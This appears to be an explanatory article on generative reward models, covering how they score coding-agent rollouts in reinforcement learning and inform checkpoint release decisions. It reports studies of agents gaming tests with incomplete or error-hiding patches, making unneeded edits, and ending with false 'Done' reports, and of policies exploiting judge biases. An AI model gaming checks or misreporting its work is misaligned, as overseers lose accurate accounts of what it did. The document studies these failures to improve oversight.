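# Generative reward models: scoring language model agents in training and deciding which checkpoints to release

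## How language model agents are trained with rewards

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reading the result, and choosing its next step. Developers usually train a model to predict text and follow instructions, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, gets a number called a reward for each attempt, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Sometimes a short program can compute the reward. Where no program can, developers may use a second language model, called a generative reward model, which reads the attempt and writes a judgement of it. Developers also use similar judgements to help decide whether a newly trained model is ready for users.

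### One training cycle

A coding agent might be given an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug that crashes an online shop's software during the export of orders to a spreadsheet, but only when a customer has left the address field empty. The agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the code. It looks for the export function, runs it to reproduce the crash, edits a file, runs the tests, and finishes with a short message about what it changed.

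The language model inside the agent is the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For the coding agent, the state is everything the model has read and written so far, and the action is whatever it writes next, including a command to run. The model samples its actions from this distribution, so two runs on the same bug usually differ. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the closing message, including every tool call and its result.

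A training cycle starts with several rollouts on the same bug, say eight. If three of them fix the crash and earn a reward of 1, while the other five earn 0, the average is 0.375. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that actions in the rollouts that scored above the average become more likely and actions in those that scored below it become less likely. The further a score is from the average, the larger the adjustment. The cycle then repeats with other bugs, and according to Lambert, such training usually runs for thousands or even millions of batches. Trainers commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as, because the reward is only a proxy for what they want.

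The training program periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so the trainers can test it, return to it if later training goes wrong, or release it to users.

In a scheme like this one, the model learns only from differences in score between attempts. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that bug. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for producing coding tasks in bulk, keeps only tasks that had both successes and failures in trial attempts.

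### Rewards from a fixed rule

The simplest source of reward is a fixed reward function, a rule that someone has programmed. For a maths problem, the rule can check whether the model's final answer exactly matches the known one. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its output. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example, a Python function that copies the candidate code and its tests into a temporary folder, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they don't. Working systems use similar rewards. The bug-repair agent in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) is rewarded based only on whether all the tests pass after its patch, the set of edits it submits. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward a standard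 recipe for software agents.

A reward that depends on whether a patch passes every test takes little compute, usually gives the same result when repeated, and can't be raised by persuasive writing. But a patch that fixes nine out of ten failing cases gets the same zero as a patch that does nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give partial credit, but Xu and colleagues found that share to be a poor guide to quality. One function may have a single demanding test while another has a hundred trivial ones, many of which passed before the agent changed anything. Their method gives more weight to groups of tests that few patches pass.

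Other trainers set the intermediate values by hand. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a repair agent works against a test whose source it cannot see:

| Outcome of the rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid patch, or a forbidden edit to the tests | 0 |
| Usable patch that fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| Passes the selected test, fails the official evaluation | 0.2 |
| Passes both, after revising the patch | 1.0 |
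| Passes both at the first attempt | 1.5 |

Someone chose each of these numbers to encourage a particular behavior. The 1.5, for instance, is there to keep the agent in the habit of getting repairs right straight away. A reward can involve many such choices. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that keeps the outcome of the task's own unit tests as the main objective and adds other criteria, including a penalty for garbled text and a check on whether the agent ran the relevant existing tests after its fix.

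### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Nobody can write a test for much of what people want from a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices. Lambert dates its core loop to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor on human comparisons between short stretches of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, making small changes to the data collection.

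The thing that these projects trained is a scalar reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To build it, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes, trainers take the instruction-following model and add a linear layer on top of its final internal representation, which turns that representation into a score. They fit the scores to human choices with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

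P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The formula converts the difference between them into the probability that a person would pick A. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and about 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, and a score of 7 is only meaningful relative to another score.

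Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over many pairs. This loss is small when the model ranks a pair as the person did and large when it reverses that ranking. For example, the loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so the second case changes the parameters more.

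With enough comparisons, a scalar reward model could in principle learn that reviewers prefer tidy patches to messy ones, but it returns only a number. If a bug fix scores badly, the trainers can't tell from the score whether the agent chose ugly variable names or deleted a safety check. They also need new comparisons whenever they want the model to account for something new.

Training still uses fixed rules alongside learned rewards. Lambert writes that the open Tülu 3 recipe added a small round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, and that DeepSeek R1 then made rewards based on checking answers the main part of training, using preference models to refine the model at the end. Several recipes from 2026 train specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning, then combine their skills in a single model.

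Generative reward models are the newest of the three sources. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which trained both generative and conventional reward models, the difference is that a generative model writes a critique of the response and then derives a score from the critique. Researchers first used language models this way to grade chatbots in evaluations, and when that worked well enough, many began using the judgements as training data. Lambert adds that generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward model benchmarks, so the case for them can't just be that they accurately predict which response people prefer. A better argument for using them is that tests leave some things unchecked.

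### What passing tests leave out

Suppose the agent hides the export bug by wrapping the whole function in a block that catches every error and writes an empty row. The export no longer crashes, so if the tests only check that it finishes, the reward is 1.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an incomplete patch for a task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 coding tasks taken from public Python projects. The patch, to the Django web framework, passes every test because the tests check only the output of one text-escaping function and never run the downstream URL-handling code, which also had to change. The paper proposes writing more tests, which would catch this error. Other faults are harder to catch with tests. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that a correct patch can still add needless complexity, duplicated logic or fragile assumptions,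 and unit tests do not check for any of these.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the problem.

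METR cautions that the agents had a single try and no feedback, that the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and that better prompting might remove many of the complaints. The finding is therefore limited and somewhat old as evidence of what agents can do. It is more useful as evidence about the reward, because a training run also scores single tries, and work that a maintainer would have sent back still passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so a different and equally good fix may fail them, although METR found this on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

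The reward also stays at 1 if the agent rewrites the shop's invoice module while fixing the export, as long as no test covers what changed. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured superfluous edits by undoing each block of a successful patch in turn and rerunning the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. Across 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, on average 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded by this measure. Of the unneeded blocks they probed, 89% changed how the program behaved, for instance by suppressing an error on some nearby input.

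Human developers' patches for the same tasks had slightly more unneeded code than the agents' did, though the agents' patches had more under a stricter check that also looked at behaviour. A model's success rate had no clear relation to how much of its code was needed, and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the relation was negative (a rank correlation of −0.59). On this evidence, models that are better at passing tests don't write tidier code, so more training on test results alone seems unlikely to fix the problem.

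The tests do not check the agent's closing message at all. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The sessions came from developers who volunteered their logs, and the paper does not present 37% as a rate for coding agents in general. These claims often accompany real work. In one case the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem under controlled conditions. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 68% of runs, and for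 every model most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

A test-based reward gives an agent the same score whether its report is honest or false. A judge that reads the whole rollout can in principle tell the difference, if it checks the report against the record of what the agent did. For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task.

### Two jobs for a judge

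A judge is a generative reward model in use. Its scores can serve as the training signal that updates the policy's parameters, or as evidence when people decide whether to release a fixed checkpoint to users.

The same flaw in a judge can affect training and release tests differently. If a judge scores every patch 0.2 too high, training is unaffected, because the average of the eight rollouts also rises by 0.2 and the differences stay the same. In a release test with a pass mark, that error could let through a checkpoint that should have failed. If a judge instead scores confident closing messages slightly too high, it adds a little noise to a one-off test of a model that was not trained with it. In training, the same bias rewards those messages, and thousands of updates will push the policy towards them whether or not the work behind them is sound. If one judge does both jobs, whatever the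 policy learned to do to raise that judge's scores will also raise its score in the release test.

A judge can also improve training by filtering tasks instead of scoring rollouts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses one to remove tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions, which makes the unit-test reward more reliable on the remaining tasks.

A judge that reads the code may still not mark down everything a maintainer would. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that grades patches in a benchmark. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 each for clarity, design and fit with the rest of the code, where 0 means a problem serious enough to block a merge. It must leave test coverage out of every score and neither reward nor penalise unrelated extra work. An agent that rewrote an invoice module while fixing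 an unrelated export bug would lose no marks for the rewrite.

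## What makes a reward model generative

A reward model is generative if a language model reads an attempt and judges it through its ordinary output, either the words it writes or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A program then converts that verdict into a reward. Some works, such as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), use the term only for models that also write out their reasoning. The wider definition used here includes judges that answer only "Yes" or "No", as some early generative reward models did in 2024.

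### From a verdict to a number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used these probabilities as a score. Their judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the next word is "Yes":

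r = p("Yes" | task, response, question)

The patch from the previous section stops the export from crashing by catching every error and writing an empty row. A judge might give "Yes" a probability of 70% for this patch and 90% for one that handles the missing address properly. It would print "Yes" both times, but the probabilities still rank the patches. Zhang and colleagues train such a judge on correct solutions followed by "Yes" and incorrect ones followed by "No", so it learns to predict that word as it would any other.

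A judge can also write a critique before giving a score. It might write that the crash is gone but the order's data no longer reaches the spreadsheet. The score can be a number in the text, such as 2 out of 10, or again the probability of "Yes", which now also depends on the critique. Because the model may write a different critique each time, Zhang and colleagues sample 32 and average the probabilities. If 8 critiques mention the lost data and each leads to a probability of 0.05, while the other 24 omit it and each leads to 0.8, the patch scores 0.61.

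A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same task and chooses between them. *Think-RM* (2025) describes one version that names the better response and another that rates how much better it is on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes the reinforcement learning of one large reasoning model, also allows ties. To turn the comparison into a reward, the judge in that paper compares the policy's answer with a reference answer when one is available. The policy gets 1 if its answer is judged at least as good as the reference, and 0 if it is judged worse.

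Other judges check only whether a response agrees with the reference, not which of the two is better. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies this method to subjects where reference answers are too loosely structured for a programmed rule to check, and uses the judge's confidence as the reward. For code, the method can give a good patch a low score because it solves the problem differently from the reference.

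The numbers below are invented, but they show how far apart the forms could be on the same patch:

| Form of judge | Possible output for the patch that writes an empty row | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict word | 70% on "Yes" | 0.70 |
| Critique, then score | "The crash is gone, but the export loses the order. 2/10" | 0.20 |
| Pairwise choice, against a patch that leaves only the address blank | The other patch is better | 0 |
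| Agreement with the maintainers' own fix | 10% on "Yes" | 0.10 |

Trainers can combine these forms, because whether the model writes a critique is a separate choice from what it compares the response with. For example, *Generative Reward Models* describes one version of its pairwise judge that chooses immediately and another that reasons first. Writing a critique takes much more computation than producing a single probability, so *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) builds both kinds of scoring into one model that can switch between them.

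### Borderline cases

A scalar reward model is not generative, although it is built on a language model. Its number comes from an added layer and isn't a statement about the response. In mathematical terms, though, the two are close. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, worked out what happens when a pairwise judge learns to answer "A" or "B" and only those two words count. If A is the better response, training minimises

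−log sigmoid(z(A) − z(B))

where z(A) and z(B) are the raw scores that the model gives to the two words before it converts them into probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, with the scores of two words in place of the scores of two responses. The remaining differences are that the judge reads both responses together, along with an instruction, and that it keeps the output layer it had as a language model.

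A language model judge that only compares an answer with a reference still counts as generative, because it reads both and gives the verdict, though this job is narrower than judging quality. A language model that writes reward code doesn't count if the code alone scores every attempt, because the code is a fixed reward function even though a model wrote it. A model that reads each patch and writes new tests for it is harder to classify. The model chooses what to check, but a program determines whether the patch passes, so it seems best to call this a hybrid.

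Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without building a separate reward model. The trained model still defines a reward implicitly:

r = β × ln(π(response | task) / π_ref(response | task))

Here π is the probability that the trained model would write the response, π_ref is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant. If training made a response 20 times as probable and β is 0.1, the reward is about 0.3. This implicit reward comes from a language model's probabilities for the response itself. The model gives no verdict on the response, so the reward falls outside the definition.

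### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

A model trained with DPO provides an implicit reward without extra training, but several groups had found that this reward ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than a scalar reward model does. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause.

One possible explanation was that raising the reward of a good answer means making the model more likely to write it, and writing good answers is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the scalar model, yet it could not write any valid routes. They also proved that a model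 can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while raising the probability of writing a correct answer by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). A model that almost never writes a correct answer can therefore learn to recognise correct answers without getting much better at writing them.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. A scalar model scores its internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. DPO instead changes the probabilities of specific words, so making "yes" more probable at some point in a sentence can make "certainly" less probable there, even though it would also fit.

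In a small experiment, both kinds of reward model were trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded to express the same opinions, the scalar models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training had lowered the implicit models' scores for paraphrases of the preferred responses.

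The results on ordinary data are less one-sided. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
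| Maths | Maths with a different surface form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but about 10 points better when chat-trained models had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Implicit rewards therefore don't always generalise worse, and a trainer who moves a reward model from chat to code has some reason to try an implicit one.

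Judges that use the probability of "Yes" handled new wording much as the scalar models did, so using language model probabilities does not in itself cause poor performance on new wording. The result also raises doubts about how much a trainer gains by replacing a scalar layer with a verdict word.

### The case for generative scoring

The case for generative scoring is that it makes better use of what a language model has already learned, can include reasons for a score, and can follow new instructions.

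A scalar reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model too, but its added layer gives no useful scores until it has learned from examples. A strong language model can judge responses with only a prompt, though its accuracy depends heavily on the model. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the better response 84.6% of the time on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so 64.5% of the time.

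Wang and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same 400,000 human-preference comparisons:

| Test | 8B scalar | 8B generative | 3B scalar | 3B generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-out pairs from the same dataset | 69.3% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness) | 76.0% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 77.2% |

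The scalar models did better on pairs like those they had trained on, and the generative models did better on other pairs. The pattern was the same with a subset of 40,000 comparisons. The evidence for the scalar advantage is weaker, because two equally good models could easily differ by 2 points by chance on 1,000 pairs. The gap of about 6 points on RewardBench is harder to attribute to chance.

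Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar loss makes it easy for a strong model to overfit, while the generative task is noisier and forces the model to learn something more general. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The generative models received both responses together, while the scalar models scored each one separately, so some of the gain may come from direct comparison. The generative models also wrote no critiques, so the result isn't evidence that written reasoning helps.

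Small changes in training also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues continued to train the 8B scalar model on text prediction as an extra objective, its scores rose to 72.7% on the held-out pairs and 77.4% on RewardBench. The same change lowered the 3B scalar model's scores on both. Their full GRAM method, which first trains the model to write pairs of responses without any preference labels, brought the 8B generative model to 70.4% on the held-out pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench.

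These figures don't contradict Lambert's observation that generative reward models tend to score lower on benchmarks. He was describing the whole field, where models differ in data and size, while Wang and colleagues held both fixed.

Evidence that written reasons help comes mainly from maths. Zhang and colleagues had a small judge choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school problems, and the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with a 20% discount for buying both, and the solution charges $8 for the pair. A scalar model gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The critique-writing judge worked out that the pair costs $16 and gave it 0.0015. The scores were closer in a second example, with 0.827 from the scalar model and 0.438 from the judge. Zhang and colleagues selected these examples, and a judge can check the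 steps of a maths solution one by one. Written reasons may help less in judging whether a patch is needlessly complicated.

The claim about new instructions is the most attractive for someone training a coding agent. If the agent keeps rewriting files it had no reason to touch, the trainers can add a sentence telling the judge to mark this down, instead of collecting new human comparisons. Rubrics, which a later section covers, build on this ability. *GRAM* offers only indirect evidence for the claim. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, the model reached 75.6% on that task, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. It needed few labels to adapt, but it still needed them, and changing only the prompt may achieve less. Training a judge to answer one fixed question could also weaken its ability to answer others.

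### Known biases

A pairwise judge may favour whichever response comes first. Wang and colleagues correct for this by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaging:

r = [p("A" | response first) + p("B" | response second)] / 2

Suppose a judge compares two identical patches and gives 0.7 to whichever comes first. The patch under test gets 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Averaging the two scores gives the correct reward of 0.5, but takes twice as many calls to the judge.

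A position bias can do more harm than a constant error, which cancels out in training. Suppose the judge returns only a choice and picks the first response whenever two are close. If every rollout is shown before the reference, all eight could win and earn a reward of 1. The policy would then learn nothing from that task, even if some patches were clearly better than others.

Length is another suspected bias, and it doesn't cancel out, because some rollouts are longer than others. Wang and colleagues tested chat models with an evaluation in which GPT-4 compares their answers with a baseline's, and which gives both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. The adjustment lowered the win rate of all six models they list, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. For the model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, the rate fell from 4.56% to 3.08%, a drop of about a third. Longer answers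 can be better answers, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is bias. If a judge does overvalue length, the policy can learn to exploit that.

A judge may also favour text in its own style, which would be a particular problem when trainers build the judge and the policy from the same model. Razin and colleagues show that style can affect reward models in general. Paraphrasing or translating the responses cut the scalar models' accuracy from 75.2% to 66.5%. Some of that drop probably comes from translation, since small models may read French and Spanish less well than English, and the drop doesn't measure a judge's preference for its own writing. Researchers could measure that preference with pairs of responses that people rate as equally good, where one response in each pair comes from the judge's own model.

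### Does the critique cause the verdict?

When a critique comes before the verdict, it is part of the text from which the model computes the verdict:

r = p("Yes" | task, response, critique, question)

A critique can affect the score only if the judge writes it before giving the verdict. Even then, the judge also has the response as input and might reach the same verdict whatever the critique contains.

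There is some evidence that a judge's verdict depends on the critique it writes. Zhang and colleagues got better results when the judge wrote critiques, and better still when they averaged the probability of "Yes" over more of them. Averaging can help only if that probability varies between samples, and with the same task and response, only the critique can make it vary.

A correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct critique. Zhang and colleagues collected critiques for training and kept only those that ended in the right verdict. Many of these were still poor, because a judge that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They got better critiques by giving the critique-writing model a reference solution. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that judges given long inputs sometimes wrote explanations that contradicted their own verdicts.

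A trainer could test whether a critique affects the score by editing the critique. If it says that a patch loses data, the trainer can change it to say that the data is safe and see whether the probability of "Yes" rises. If the probability barely moves, the critique is a poor guide to why the patch got its score, and it could mislead trainers who read critiques to find out what their reward is teaching the policy.

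### Failures on long inputs

Coding agents produce long records of files, commands and test results. Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to test reward models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In a first test with four generative judges, most did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly perfect at answering questions about a document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from choosing randomly between two responses. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on long reasoning tasks.

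Their larger test gives a more mixed picture. The table shows a selection of judges, with their scores on the short inputs of RewardBench for comparison:

| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K tokens | 128K tokens | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 85.4% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
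| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 80.9% | 88.1% |

Not every judge fails from 4,000 tokens on, but a good score on short inputs is weak evidence of a good score on long ones. These five judges are within 8 points of each other on RewardBench and 80 points apart at 128,000 tokens.

A score near zero can't come from poor judgement alone, because random guessing would get about half the pairs right. The judge more likely returned no usable verdict, since Tang and colleagues found that judges often didn't follow the required output format when inputs were long. Other judgements were in the right format but didn't reflect the context.

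The benchmark takes many of its correct answers from automatic measures, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference text, and a judge that disagrees with such a measure may be right. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well handle these lengths better. Tang and colleagues also improved the older judges with further training, which raised Con-J-Qwen2-7B's average across all lengths from 30.7% to 58.4% with almost no loss on RewardBench. Qwen3-8B rose from 38.4% to 62.1% but lost more than 3 points on short inputs.

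Missing verdicts can harm a training run more than random ones. If the program records a missing verdict as a reward of 0, agents that read more files and run more tests will lose reward just because their records are longer, and the policy will learn to check less.

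## Training the judge and giving it more time to think

Trainers can improve on a prompted judge if they know which responses people preferred. A program can check the judge's verdicts against those preferences, so the judge can learn through reinforcement learning, as the coding agent learned to fix bugs.

### Principles, critiques and scores

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM in this way, starting from Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The judge first writes principles, which are criteria specific to the query. For the export bug, these might be that every order must still reach the spreadsheet and that the patch should change nothing else. The judge then critiques each response against these principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

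Good principles can make a judge more accurate, but models don't reliably write them unaided. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles for a set of difficult chat comparisons, its accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Liu and colleagues then kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8%, and Gemma 2 27B rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. The filter relied on the correct answers to the same comparisons, so a judge without those answers would probably gain less.

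The training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning teaches the judge to write principles as part of the judgement. In the first stage, the model judges each comparison several times. The trainers discard judgements that pick the wrong response, drop comparisons that the model always gets right, and fine-tune the model on the remaining judgements. They can also add a hint that names the best response to get correct judgements of harder comparisons. But the hint sometimes led the model to cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

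The second stage is reinforcement learning. When there are two or more responses, the reward is

R = +1 if the preferred response gets a higher score than every other response, and −1 otherwise

If people preferred the second of three patches, the judge earns +1 for scores of 6, 8 and 3, but −1 for 6, 6 and 3. The preferred patch has to outscore the others, but the size of its lead and the order of the other two don't matter. The judge has to match a known score only when it sees a single response. These comparisons teach it to rank responses to the same task, but not to give scores that mean the same thing across tasks, which a release test with a pass mark would need.

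DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% on four tests of reward models, compared with 67.8% for a more ordinary judge that Liu and colleagues built from the same model. DeepSeek-GRM's average fell to 67.5% without the principles. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7% even without the filtered judgements from the first stage.

A scalar model from the same base averaged 68.6%, so the overall difference is small. But the scalar model did better on questions with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%) and much worse on RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% against 69.0%).

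### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge should gain most from working through the problem when the question has a checkable answer. Three other projects from 2025 trained judges to reason at length before choosing between two responses.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) told their judge to sort each task into one of two types. For chat, the judge writes a weighted rubric and applies it to both responses. For maths, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself, then compares the responses with its own solution. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on about 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

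The best 32-billion-parameter judge from Chen, Li and colleagues averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model they list, which has 70 billion parameters. On the code questions in RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style, the judge scored 74.1%, against 63% for the previous best. They write that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it produced most of the improvement in their own comparison. It raised a 32B model's score on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5%, and the rubrics, task types and borrowed reasoning together added another 1.9 points.

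*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges trained by reinforcement learning without any examples of how to judge. The starting models had already learned to reason about other problems. The paper also gives the cleanest test of whether reasoning helps, because it includes a second judge trained on the same data to give its verdict immediately. These are the RewardBench results for the 32B models:

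| Category | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Reasoning improved results a lot on maths and code but made them slightly worse on chat. The 7B judges showed a similar pattern, gaining 10.5 points on maths and code but losing 4.8 on safety. This fits the earlier evidence for written critiques, which came mainly from maths.

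Both projects found that judges became more accurate when they could write longer reasoning. But length alone isn't enough. In Liu and colleagues' test on 300 RewardBench questions, DeepSeek-R1, a large general reasoning model, did worse than a 236B judge that had completed only the first stage of their training.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained a judge without human comparisons. For each of 17,000 chat prompts, a language model produced the worse response by distorting the prompt and answering the distorted version, so the response was fluent but slightly off the point. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response was one with a wrong answer. Training on these 22,000 pairs raised the 70B judge's score from 65.8% to 69.6% on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers.

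Whitehouse and colleagues also measured how much the order of the responses mattered. On PPE's checkable questions, an untrained 8B model was right about 54% of the time in either order, but in both orders only 30.2% of the time. Training with both orders raised that figure to 39.1%, and giving a reward only when both verdicts were right raised it to 43.9%. They also used the same pairs to train a judge that scored each response separately, with a reward whenever the better response got the higher score. This judge did better still, ranking 53.8% of pairs correctly and giving equal scores to 9.4%.

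Scoring rollouts separately is also convenient in training, because eight rollouts need only eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a compromise that takes less computation than comparing every pair. It compares each of eight responses with four others chosen at random, then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings served as rewards for a 7B policy, which improved steadily on two tests of general knowledge and science even though the judge had no reference answers.

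### Voting and shared errors

A judge can also use extra computation to judge the same responses several times. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles and critiques each time, and a program adds up the scores. The totals separate responses more finely than single scores do, because five judgements on a 10-point scale can produce any total from 5 to 50. The program also shuffles the responses before each judgement to limit position bias.

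Suppose a judge picks the better of two patches 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority of five verdicts is right if at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With 31 independent verdicts, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But the verdicts come from one model reading the same patches, so they often make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of tasks and only 30% of the time on the rest, where a confident closing message usually misleads it. It is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 94% of the ordinary tasks and 16% of the misleading ones, or 79% of all tasks. More votes would leave accuracy at about 80%, because they also make the wrong answer on the misleading tasks more certain.

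The gains in practice are smaller than in either calculation:

| Judge | Test | One judgement | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Four benchmarks | 69.9% | 71.0% (32 judgements) |
| J1 8B | PPE | 59.8% | 61.3% (32) |
| J1 70B | PPE | 69.6% | 70.4% (32) |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | RewardBench | 82.2% | 84.8% (16) |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | RewardBench | 91.2% | 91.9% (16) |

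Liu and colleagues report a larger gain of 3.1 points from 32 votes, measured from the 67.9% accuracy of a single randomly sampled judgement. The judge scored 69.9% when it always picked its most probable next word. That is the fairer baseline for someone deciding whether to run 32 judgements, and the gain over it is about 1.1 points.

Shared errors are probably the main reason these gains are small, but the tests also limit the scores. Some of the correct answers record one person's preference, and another person might have chosen differently, so no amount of voting would reach 100%. Asking for new principles each time doesn't seem to make the errors much more independent, since eight votes added 0.7 points to DeepSeek-GRM's score with principles and 0.5 points without them.

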